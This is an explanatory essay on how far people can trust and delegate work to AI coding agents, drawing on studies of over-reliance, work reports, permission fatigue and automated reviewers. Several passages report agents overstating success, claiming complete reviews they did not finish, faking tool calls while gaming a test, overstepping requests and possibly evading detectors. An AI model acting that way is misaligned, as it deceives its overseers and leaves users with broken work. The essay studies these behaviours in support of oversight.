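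We can't tell from these records whether users became better judges, because Biswas and Lin did not know which answers were right and counted anyone who silently checked a source and moved on as having accepted the answer. Users may also have received links because they were already sceptical and asked for them. Biswas and Lin cite experiments suggesting that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when the support behind them is weak.

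General warnings seem to do little. In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, one group learned beforehand that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's assessment. This group scored higher on questions about the AI's limitations. Compared with people who had seen no examples, their ratings of individual assessments were better calibrated by some measures of the AI's performance but not by others. Their general trust in the system did not differ once the researchers controlled for people's prior attitudes. Showing people confident or unconfident examples made no difference either.

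The study measured ratings, so it can't show whether anyone would have rejected more wrong assessments. But a general warning doesn't help people much when they have to decide about a particular case. If the programmer learns that her agent often mishandles bundled goods, she knows which orders to check, whereas hearing that it "can make mistakes" only lets her trust all its work a little less.

### Making people think first

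Designers can make people think before they accept an answer, instead of showing them more information. Psychologists call such measures *cognitive forcing functions*, and doctors use some, such as checklists, to avoid hasty diagnoses. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people had to decide for themselves before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

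| Picking the ingredient | Explanation shown at once | Made to think first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing measures reduced over-reliance without improving overall results. Judging by the averages, people also accepted fewer right answers, roughly 67 per cent instead of 72. Because right answers were three times as common as wrong ones, this cancelled out most of the benefit. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers still widened from about 8 percentage points to about 19, so people had become better at telling good suggestions from bad. A firm would gain from this wherever a missed error does more harm than a needless correction. But people who had no AI did much better on the cases the AI got wrong.

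Some participants were also told how confident the AI was when it was unsure. Their results did not differ significantly from those of participants who saw only the explanation, which is another reason to be cautious about stated confidence.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, though not as more mentally demanding. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. More clearly, participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. Designers who choose the version users prefer may therefore choose the one that protects users least when the AI is wrong. With the forcing designs, all participants got better at picking the ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only those who enjoy effortful thinking clearly improved at the whole task, including the replacement.

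Forcing people to decide first is harder with agents. Choosing an ingredient takes seconds, but if the programmer had to write the tax change herself before seeing the agent's version, she would have no reason to delegate it. She could instead spend a few minutes beforehand working out the correct tax on two or three orders, then compare her figures with the agent's result. Just adding a pause or a button is less promising, since Claude Code's permission requests also interrupted the work and users approved nearly all of them.

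### Which forms deserve the most confidence?

The table ranks these measures by the strength of the evidence that they help people tell good work from bad. The order in the middle is a judgement, because the studies used different tasks and measured different things.

| Measure | Effect on telling good work from bad | Tested with agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Display that makes errors cheap to see | Fewer wrong answers accepted, and better results on hard tasks (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | No |
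| Making people think first | Fewer wrong answers accepted, but no better results overall (Buçinca and colleagues) | No |
| Stated confidence | Can point to most errors, but no clear benefit to users yet | No |
| Sources | Experiments point both ways (Biswas and Lin) | Only as part of a trace |
| Reasoning trace | Large apparent benefit, mostly explained by other differences (Yan and colleagues) | Yes, but not on its own |
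| General warning about limits | Small and inconsistent effect on ratings | No |
| Plan shown in advance | People trusted flawed and sound plans equally (He and colleagues) | Yes, but without a group that saw no plan |
| Explanation that argues for the answer | No benefit overall, and harm on two of three tasks when the AI was wrong | No |

Neither of the two studies of agents tested a list of changes or a record of past performance. A record should mainly help people decide which kinds of job to delegate. Ventura and colleagues cite experiments in which the accuracy people observed often influenced them more than the accuracy they were told about. A useful record therefore has to show how the work turned out as well as what the agent did.

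A list of changes might work well because it shows the work itself, and a programmer can read ten changed lines quickly. For a job that would take a person a week, the list could be thousands of lines long, and reading it would take about as much effort as any other review. The maze experiments suggest showing her something designed to expose errors instead. For the tax job, that could be a table of last month's orders that shows the tax before and after the change and marks every order whose total changed. She could then spot a wrong rounding rule in seconds, provided the figures came from running the program and not from the agent's description of its work.

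## Can an agent's own account of its work be believed?

Engineers design a cockpit display separately from the autopilot it describes, and they can test it against other instruments before anyone flies with it. An agent's plan, running commentary and final report, however, all come from the model whose work the user is trying to judge, so one misunderstanding can cause errors in both the work and the account of it. If the agent at the online shop misreads the rule on bundled goods, it will probably report that it applied the rule correctly.

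Managers have always had to judge employees partly by what the employees tell them. Researchers studying trust in automation, including Lee and See, mostly assumed that someone other than the machine had designed the information people saw.

### Plans, logs and reports

An agent's work is also recorded in a log that the agent doesn't write. The software around the agent adds an entry each time the agent opens a file or runs a command. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such logs with agents' plans and final reports in 5,851 coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection, containing 355,942 actions. They sorted planned, logged and reported actions into six types, such as reading, writing and executing, and compared the sequences.

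Suppose an agent plans to read the tax code, edit it and run the tests. It reads one file, edits two and never runs the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log in the planned order, so the divergence between plan and log is one-third. If the agent reports that it edited the code and ran the tests, both reported steps match the plan but only one matches the log.

In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, the average divergence was 36 per cent, and agents never carried out about 28 per cent of the steps they had planned. These figures are approximate because a language model extracted the plans, and about a fifth of the steps it listed were not in the agents' text. Departing from the plan was not a sign of bad work, since developers were no more likely to change or delete the code later. But a programmer who approves a plan has only a rough idea of what the agent will do.

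On average, a final report referred to 9.4 per cent of the actions in the log. The figure is low mostly because the reports were short and each claim could match only one action. A typical report made four claims about a session of 59 actions, so even a perfect report of that length would have scored about 7 per cent. The log also covered the whole session, while the report was only the last message, which may have dealt with only the last request. Users can't reconstruct an agent's work from its report, but the low figure doesn't show that the agent was hiding anything.

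The more worrying result is that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled that plan (a correlation of 0.55). Across all sessions, though, reports were typically no closer to the plan than to the log. Part of the correlation may come from the measures, since a log with few types of action will match both the plan and the report badly. The measures also sort actions into only six broad types, so they can't distinguish one edit from another. If the pattern is real, reports are least dependable when the agent has changed course, which is when a user who read the plan most needs an accurate report.

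Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims, but they drew no conclusions from the count because their method was unreliable. They used a language model, which classified 35.3 per cent of claims as unsupported by the log. When they checked 99 of the model's classifications by hand, they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. The model had classified 67 per cent of those claims as supported, compared with 36 per cent in the check by hand. One claim they rejected was "All tests pass", from an agent that had searched through the test files but never run them.

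### Reports of finished work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) made a more careful count in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. One researcher compared 435 reports from SWE-chat with the records of the work, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of the reports, and three or more in 13 per cent. Their figures imply that about a fifth of the individual claims they could settle were unfaithful. SWE-chat consists of logs that developers chose to publish, so the rate in private company code could differ.

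To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims into categories, with some claims in more than one. Users had challenged each of these claims, and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent changed one form and reported the job complete, but the page used other controls |
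| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent counted 14 items on a list of 10 |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent presented a possible cause of a fault as established |
| Evidence from the wrong place | 8.3% | The agent called a new version healthy after a check of the old one |

An agent can do real work and still make false claims about it. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. A programmer who checked only that the tests passed would have missed the error.

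In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents disclose unfinished work. They asked 12 models to review sets of files containing planted defects, such as the code of a billing service, and to report what they had covered. A file counted as covered if a single distinctive line of it appeared in the log, and all the files would have fitted into each model's working memory. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 68 per cent of 1,140 runs.

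| What the agent did and reported | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

At most 47 per cent of the claims of a complete review were true, even assuming that every agent that opened all the files made such a claim. The agents that admitted gaps missed the most defects, but their users knew to look further. Coverage improved when the researchers required six of the models to share the work among several agents, but at least 83 per cent of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

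These rates don't apply to ordinary jobs. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews long and scattered the evidence because simpler reviews did not reliably produce the behaviour. Newer models have also replaced several of the ones they tested. But long, tedious reviews are among the jobs people most want to delegate and would most like to avoid checking.

Admissions of failure seem much more believable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that conflicted with the records. All nine claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records.

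An agent could become much more useful by reporting more of its failures, even if it never got better at the work. Suppose it gets 80 out of 100 invoice jobs right but reports success on 96, so 83 per cent of its success reports are correct. If the programmer redoes the jobs the agent reports as failed and checks the rest as before, delegation takes about 246 minutes a job, against 120 by hand. If the agent reported 18 of its 20 failures, 98 per cent of its success reports would be correct, and delegation would take 78 minutes a job.

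Smyth and colleagues suspect that training causes these misleading accounts, but they did not test this. If developers reward attempts that look successful, a model can earn the reward by claiming to have finished a tedious job, which takes less work than finishing it. OpenAI has tried to correct this by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding those that admitted failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94 per cent of the reviews they left incomplete.

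### Does stated reasoning reflect what produced the answer?

A model's stated reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. Faithfulness is harder to test than the accuracy of a report, because no log shows why a model chose one answer over another.

Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They might ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention the professor. Researchers also alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If inserting a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

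In early 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). The same paper cites Young (2026), who tested 12 models that anyone can download and found faithfulness rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Training method predicted a model's rate better than size did.

The higher figures don't prove that models have become more faithful, because the two sets of tests covered different models. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) warns that results also depend on the classifier used to decide whether a passage of reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young's rates may not apply to the leading proprietary models of late 2026. There is also some evidence that training can make models less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment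 in which rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) looks for unfaithful reasoning in a model's internal computation as well as in its text. Such methods could eventually provide something like a log of the model's reasoning, but they require access to its internals, which users of proprietary agents don't have.

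Many users see little of the reasoning. Only 11.5 per cent of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning text, and that text was usually so short that they took it to be a summary. A summary can leave out an admission that was in the full reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a similar gap between models' reasoning and their final answers.

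Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of METR argued in August 2025 that reasoning may be highly informative even when a hint test shows it to be unfaithful. A model can easily follow a hint without mentioning it, but it may be unable to solve a long problem without writing out the intermediate steps. In the tax job, the agent's reasoning could reliably show which rounding rule it used but give the wrong reason for choosing it.

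### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

An agent can also mislead its user because it doesn't recognise the limits of what it knows. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. The rest are questions it declined to answer or got partly right. The rate leaves out lucky guesses because they count as correct.

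The rate was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model listed, and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Capability doesn't explain the difference, since Carbon was first in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking in late October (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) and Astra was second in mid-November.

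Suppose two models each answer 65 of every 100 questions correctly. On the other 35, the first gives a wrong answer 4 per cent of the time and otherwise declines to answer, so 98 per cent of the answers it gives are right. The second gives a wrong answer 59 per cent of the time, so only 76 per cent of the answers it gives are right. On minor points, a programmer could accept the first model's answers but would have to check the second's.

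These rates measure knowledge of the world, so they can't be used to predict how often an agent will misreport its own work. An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened usually has a log showing that it didn't open the file. But guessing matters when a job depends on an outside fact. An agent that doesn't know the tax rate for a product can write a guess into the code, and may present it in its report as confidently as everything else.

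### Checking accounts against outside records

A clear report can persuade people whether or not it is true, as the fluent explanations in earlier experiments did. An unfaithful report therefore raises trust without making the agent more trustworthy. The programmer can avoid this by relying on records made outside the agent, such as the log, the list of changed lines and the results of tests that the shop's own system runs.

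Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite studies in which people found agent logs cumbersome to check, and in which an interface designed to expose errors raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Log entries can also mislead. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a code checker but kept only the output line giving the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none). The checker can print that line even when it has found problems, but the agent reported "All clean".

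The agent may even be able to falsify the log, which is an independent record only if the agent can't write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

An agent's imperfect reports are still useful when people can check them against records such as logs, because specific claims help them find what to check. If an agent writes "Rounding tests passed on the final version; bundled orders not tested" instead of "All done," a programmer knows which log entry to look up and what was left untested.

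Software can check some of an agent's claims about its work. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the log. It caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, while the same model caught 60 per cent when simply asked to find them. Of the claims the detector flagged, 91 per cent were unfaithful. Only about 3 per cent of the claims it left unflagged were unfaithful, compared with about 20 per cent of all claims. The researchers have not yet tested whether the detector improves users' decisions, and they warn that training agents against it could teach them to evade it.

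A detector that checks claims also can't flag what a report leaves out. In 27.5 per cent of the incomplete file-review runs, the agent neither claimed full coverage nor mentioned the gap. Smyth and colleagues found those gaps by comparing the list of requested files with the log. The programmer could do the same by deciding beforehand what the log must contain, such as a full test run after the last edit, and checking for it whatever the report says.

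## Can limits, undo and independent checks take the place of trust?

A shop can delegate more work to an agent without trusting it more. The delegation rule represents trust only through *p*, the believed chance that the work is acceptable. Restricting what the agent can access, or keeping a way to undo its changes, lowers *L*, the loss from a missed failure. Tests and independent reviewers raise *d*, the share of failures caught, or lower *v*, the time checking takes.

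Suppose the shop offers the invoice job to the colleague who believes the agent succeeds only half the time. The shop could hold new invoices for a day before sending them, so that a missed failure takes ten hours to repair instead of a hundred. It could also compare every total with a separate calculation, which catches 99 per cent of failures and takes no more of her time.

| Safeguards on the invoice job | Cost as the doubter sees it (minutes) | Cost at the true success rate (minutes) |
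|---|---|---|
| Usual check only | 683 | 294 |
| Invoices held for a day | 143 | 78 |
| Separate calculation | 124 | 71 |
| Both | 97 | 60 |

The job takes 120 minutes by hand, so she won't delegate it with only one of the safeguards but will delegate it if she has both. Her opinion of the agent is the same in every case.

### What developers ask for

Reliability was the most common condition for granting agents more autonomy in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, appearing in 66 per cent of answers. Being able to observe what the agent does and why appeared in 35 per cent, bounds such as permissions and approval points in 34 per cent, and reversibility in 19 per cent. One respondent wanted it to be hard for an agent to cause serious damage without anyone noticing.

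Ninety developers also named the one thing they would fix or add to their agents. Reliability came up about as often in these answers as in those about autonomy. Limits came up in 32 per cent of the answers about autonomy and 12 per cent of those about fixes, and observability in 28 and 14 per cent. This may be partly because the question about fixes asked for a single change. Still, developers seem to want limits and observability particularly as conditions for giving an agent more freedom.

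Limits also seem to persuade more people to grant an agent permission than reputation does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Eighty-two per cent said they were more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment, 81 per cent when the access was clearly bounded, and 57 per cent when they trusted the tool or its vendor. These answers describe what people say they would do. In the survey of 203 developers, only 20 per cent logged or audited what their agents did.

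### Why asking permission stops working

The safeguard those developers used most was approval or a warning before risky actions. People who face many approval requests stop reading them, a problem called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as the reason for automating approval. Users accepted 93 per cent of requests in March 2026, and 97 per cent by August. They could avoid the requests by using a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach, but they had to configure it for each new capability. They could also switch off the checks.

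To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer.

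People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised 18 actions in an agent's simulated day, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Judging by the published differences, participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked about 60 per cent of the overreach. They saw only 18 requests, more than a third of them bad, whereas Anthropic's testers met a single bad request among many good ones. The difference fits Bainbridge's observation that people are poor at monitoring a system that usually works.

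Yan had another group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Fixed rules should reduce fatigue, because people decide once and the software applies the decision, but this group blocked only about 40 per cent of the overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. A limit that people can waive at any moment depends on their attention as much as an ordinary request does.

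### A second model as reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides whether risky actions may go ahead. Reading files and editing them within the project need no review. For most other actions, the reviewer compares what the agent is about to do with what the user asked for. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because Anthropic worried that the agent could talk it into a bad decision. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed, and after repeated blocks it has to ask the user.

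| Test of auto mode | Reviewer's errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the trial with testers | Missed 11% |

The 17 per cent is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. A fast first stage missed only 6.6 per cent of those actions, but it blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. Anthropic chose to add a slower second stage, which removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

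*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex. In its illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. The reviewer judges the other 720 and refuses 7, and the agent stops to ask a person about 3. The sandbox therefore accounts for most of the reduction in interruptions. The reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of invented cases in which an agent overstepped, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that it "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

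Automated review is clearly better than a person who approves everything. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

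### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

A second check adds little if it misses the same failures as the first. Suppose the agent gets 200 of 1,000 invoice jobs wrong. The programmer's usual check, which relies on tests the agent wrote, catches 160 of them. The shop then adds a second model that catches 80 per cent of failures when it works alone.

If the two checks miss failures for unrelated reasons, the second model catches 32 of the remaining 40. Together the checks then catch 96 per cent of failures, and delegating takes 106 minutes a job, ignoring the second model's running time. But most of those 40 failures may come from a misreading of the rule on bundled goods that the agent built into its tests and the second model shares. If the second model catches only 8 of the 40, the checks together catch 84 per cent and delegating takes 247 minutes. The shop would delegate only in the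 first case, although the second model's overall score is 80 per cent in both.

In Anthropic's trial, the automated reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught 6 of those. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the reviewer's. Using both the reviewer and the testers would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

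Models are most likely to share errors when they have similar training, work from the same ambiguous instruction or lack the same fact. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents' failures are more correlated when the agents are too similar. A reviewer from another developer may help, but it will still go wrong if the instruction is wrong. Giving the reviewer different evidence is probably more useful. Anthropic's reviewer did worse when it could also see the agent's messages and the results of its actions. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes running each command in a disposable copy of the system first, so that the reviewer can judge what the command did. For the tax job, the best second check would be a set of orders for which an accountant had worked out the correct tax without seeing the agent's code. These tests take almost no time to rerun, and the agent's misreading can't affect them.

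### Outside tests and public failure records

A company that tests its own safeguard may tune it to the test without meaning to. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, avoided this when it tested auto mode with invented attacks. It showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks, Anthropic improved the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic never saw. Across both sets, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. This is better evidence than an internal score, although Anthropic worked with Apollo on the test and published the result itself. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so Anthropic cautions that 7 per cent is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

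Published failures show what a safeguard has to prevent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the outcome was clear, 40 per cent of the harm was permanent, 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair and 31 per cent was easy to reverse. In 68 per cent of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. The reports can't be used to estimate *p*, because people are more likely to publicise a disaster than a nuisance and nobody knows how many jobs went well. They can help a firm estimate *L* and decide which files to back up.

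### What undo can reach

Zhong and colleagues also built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, and saves snapshots the agent can restore. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden, destructive side effects, and agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the damage looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject it before it became permanent. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted users less. Staging replaces many small approvals with one decision at the end, when the user can see what changed.

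Undoing an agent's actions is harder to guarantee outside a folder of files. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that agents use into five classes of reversibility. A reviewer working with AI help matched the paper's draft ratings in only 75 of 148 cases, so even people who study the question can disagree about what is reversible. The paper's experiments show that recovery depends on what the system saved beforehand and what has changed since. If a shop takes 50 orders after a faulty database update, restoring yesterday's copy removes the fault but also deletes those orders.

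The repair can fail too, and *UndoBench* (2026) includes tests of this. It also separates actions that software can reverse from those it can only compensate for. For example, a refund returns a customer's money, but the customer has still received a wrong invoice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds it even rarer for external effects such as payments.

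### Passing the loss to someone else

Liability and insurance change who pays for a failure. If a contract made the agent's supplier pay for wrong invoices, the shop's own *L* would fall and the shop might delegate the job. Its customers would receive just as many wrong invoices, though the supplier would have a stronger reason to improve the agent. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter "liability firebreaks" for irreversible tasks, and warn that responsibility can become unclear when agents pass work to other agents.

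Insurance wouldn't make the invoice job worth delegating. With the usual check, missed failures waste an average of 240 minutes a job, so an insurer would have to charge at least the value of that time to break even. Insurance makes more sense for a firm that could afford the average loss but not a rare disaster. It can also weaken checking. If the insurer paid for every loss, the programmer would have no financial reason to spend 25 minutes looking for failures, and without her check the average loss would rise to 1,200 minutes. An insurer could counter this by making the shop bear part of each loss, or by requiring tests and backups.

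Firms can't assume that their existing insurance covers an agent's mistakes. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the market is split and that most insurers' policies don't mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute. AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). The head of the insurance broker Marsh has warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Cyber insurance may not cover these mistakes either. Insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack, and an agent that deletes a database using access its owner gave it may not fit the definition, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers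 Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026).

Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risk, argues that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Her business benefits if firms worry about this, but the other reports are consistent with her claim. Insurers may also refuse a risk because they have too few records to price it, so an exclusion doesn't prove that agents are unreliable.

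### Trusting the safeguard instead

A programmer who relies on a safeguard still has to judge how good the safeguard is. If she believes the separate calculation catches 99 per cent of invoice failures, she expects delegation to take 71 minutes. If it actually catches only 80 per cent, delegation takes 294 minutes. She could judge the agent correctly and still lose almost three hours a job compared with doing the work by hand.

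Safeguards can also make people less careful. Three of the 18 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention to permission requests when the agent worked in a controlled environment, and 34 per cent of survey respondents had become less careful about requests over time. Paying less attention is reasonable if the sandbox's limits hold, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that this depends on correct configuration. Even then, a sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it. A firm can measure how much its safeguards catch by planting harmless faults and counting how many get through.

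Human attention is best saved for irreversible actions. In Anthropic's February sample, 0.8 per cent of tool calls appeared irreversible, so a person asked to approve only those would get about 8 requests per 1,000 actions. Fewer requests should help people pay attention to each one, but most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

Some harm can't be undone and also goes unnoticed. If an agent sends customers' details to an outside service, the shop can't make the recipient forget them, and it may never learn that they left. A leak that nobody notices is also missing from the records people use to judge the agent or its safeguards. The programmer then has to either trust the agent with the data or keep the data away from it. Of the people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 62 per cent said they would never give an agent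 access to sensitive data.

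## How do trust and capability affect the pace of deployment?

How quickly people delegate work to agents depends on what is holding them back. If distrust is the limit, agents become capable of more work than people give them, and delegation can rise quickly when opinion or a default setting changes. If reliability is the limit, delegation grows as models improve. If verification is the limit, it grows as tests and tools improve and as reviewers have more time.

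### After a strong model release

Suppose a much better model comes out tomorrow at the same price as the old one. Each limit predicts something different:

| Limit | First weeks | Following months | If a new default gives agents more autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | People try the model but supervise it as before | Autonomy rises as good results become known, even for older models | Results stay as good |
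| Reliability | Autonomy rises on jobs the new model gets right | Growth levels off until the next release | Errors rise |
| Verification | Agents produce more, and work waits for review | Accepted work rises only where checking gets cheaper | More errors go unnoticed |

In the third case, a shop whose reviewers have ten hours a week can check 24 jobs at 25 minutes each. An agent that works twice as fast doesn't change that number, but cutting each check to ten minutes would raise it to 60.

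Changing a product's default settings can very quickly lead people to use capabilities that were already available. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, give an example from ChatGPT in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Distrust is unlikely to explain the earlier figure, since many people had probably never tried the thinking models.

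Auto mode in Claude Code bears more directly on trust. Anthropic reports that people on its team and enterprise plans who use it ship about 25 per cent more pull requests. That would fit the deployment overhang the company describes. OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also argue that people ask too little of existing models, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. However, all three companies sell AI, and people who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway. More pull requests also need not mean more finished work, as Chen and Stratton found. The figure would be evidence that people trust agents too little only if the extra code proved as reliable as the rest.

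### Why earned trust takes time

A user can build justified trust in an agent by watching it succeed, but this takes many tasks. If an agent fails each task independently with probability *f*, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − f)^n. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *f* is about 3/*n*. So *n* tasks without a failure rule out any failure rate above about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence.

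Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure. A programmer who delegates 20 tasks a week would need nearly three years to reach that number, while a thousand such programmers who pooled their records would need about a day.

She can stop checking sooner if mistakes are cheap. Using the earlier figures for the tax job, where a 25-minute check catches 80 per cent of failures, the delegation rule gives the failure rate below which the check no longer pays:

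| Cost of a missed failure | Check stops paying below | Clean tasks needed | Time at 20 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours (sales report) | 1 in 15 | 45 | just over 2 weeks |
| 100 hours (invoices) | 1 in 190 | 560 | 28 weeks |
| 520 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 weeks |

Few real records are free of failures, and a single failure raises the number of tasks needed from 3,000 to about 4,700. Even a good agent that fails on average once in 4,300 tasks has only an even chance of completing 3,000 without a failure.

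Someone also has to check that each task was completed without failure. If the programmer's check misses a fifth of failures, she needs 3,750 tasks with no detected failure, and even 3,000 checks would take her 1,250 hours. A shortage of checking time therefore slows both the work and the growth of justified trust.

The tasks must also resemble the ones she wants to delegate next. If none of her 3,000 orders included bundled goods, she has learned nothing about how the agent taxes them. Pooling results with other people makes the resemblance harder to judge, because she may not know what their tasks were like.

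### What a new model does to the record

A strict user would restart the count with every new model. If the programmer did this and the model changed every three months, she would never get beyond 260 tasks, enough to rule out failure rates above about 1 in 87. If she instead counted each older model's record at half the weight of its successor's, her total would level off at the equivalent of 520 tasks, which is still slightly too few to stop checking invoices, no matter how long she continued.

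Half is an invented figure. The right discount depends on whether the new model fails on the same jobs as the old one. A higher average score doesn't show this, because a model can do better overall and still fail at something its predecessor handled well.

Users may not notice when the model behind their agent changes. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI began sending some tasks given to Dots, its personal agents, to models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, and that it released two more models later that month. Someone who had used a Dot since its launch in September could have built up a record of its work that mixed results from several models.

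The shop's tests, backups and access limits stay in place when the model changes. If the shop has kept old jobs and their correct answers, it can rerun those jobs on the new model and rebuild part of the track record within hours.

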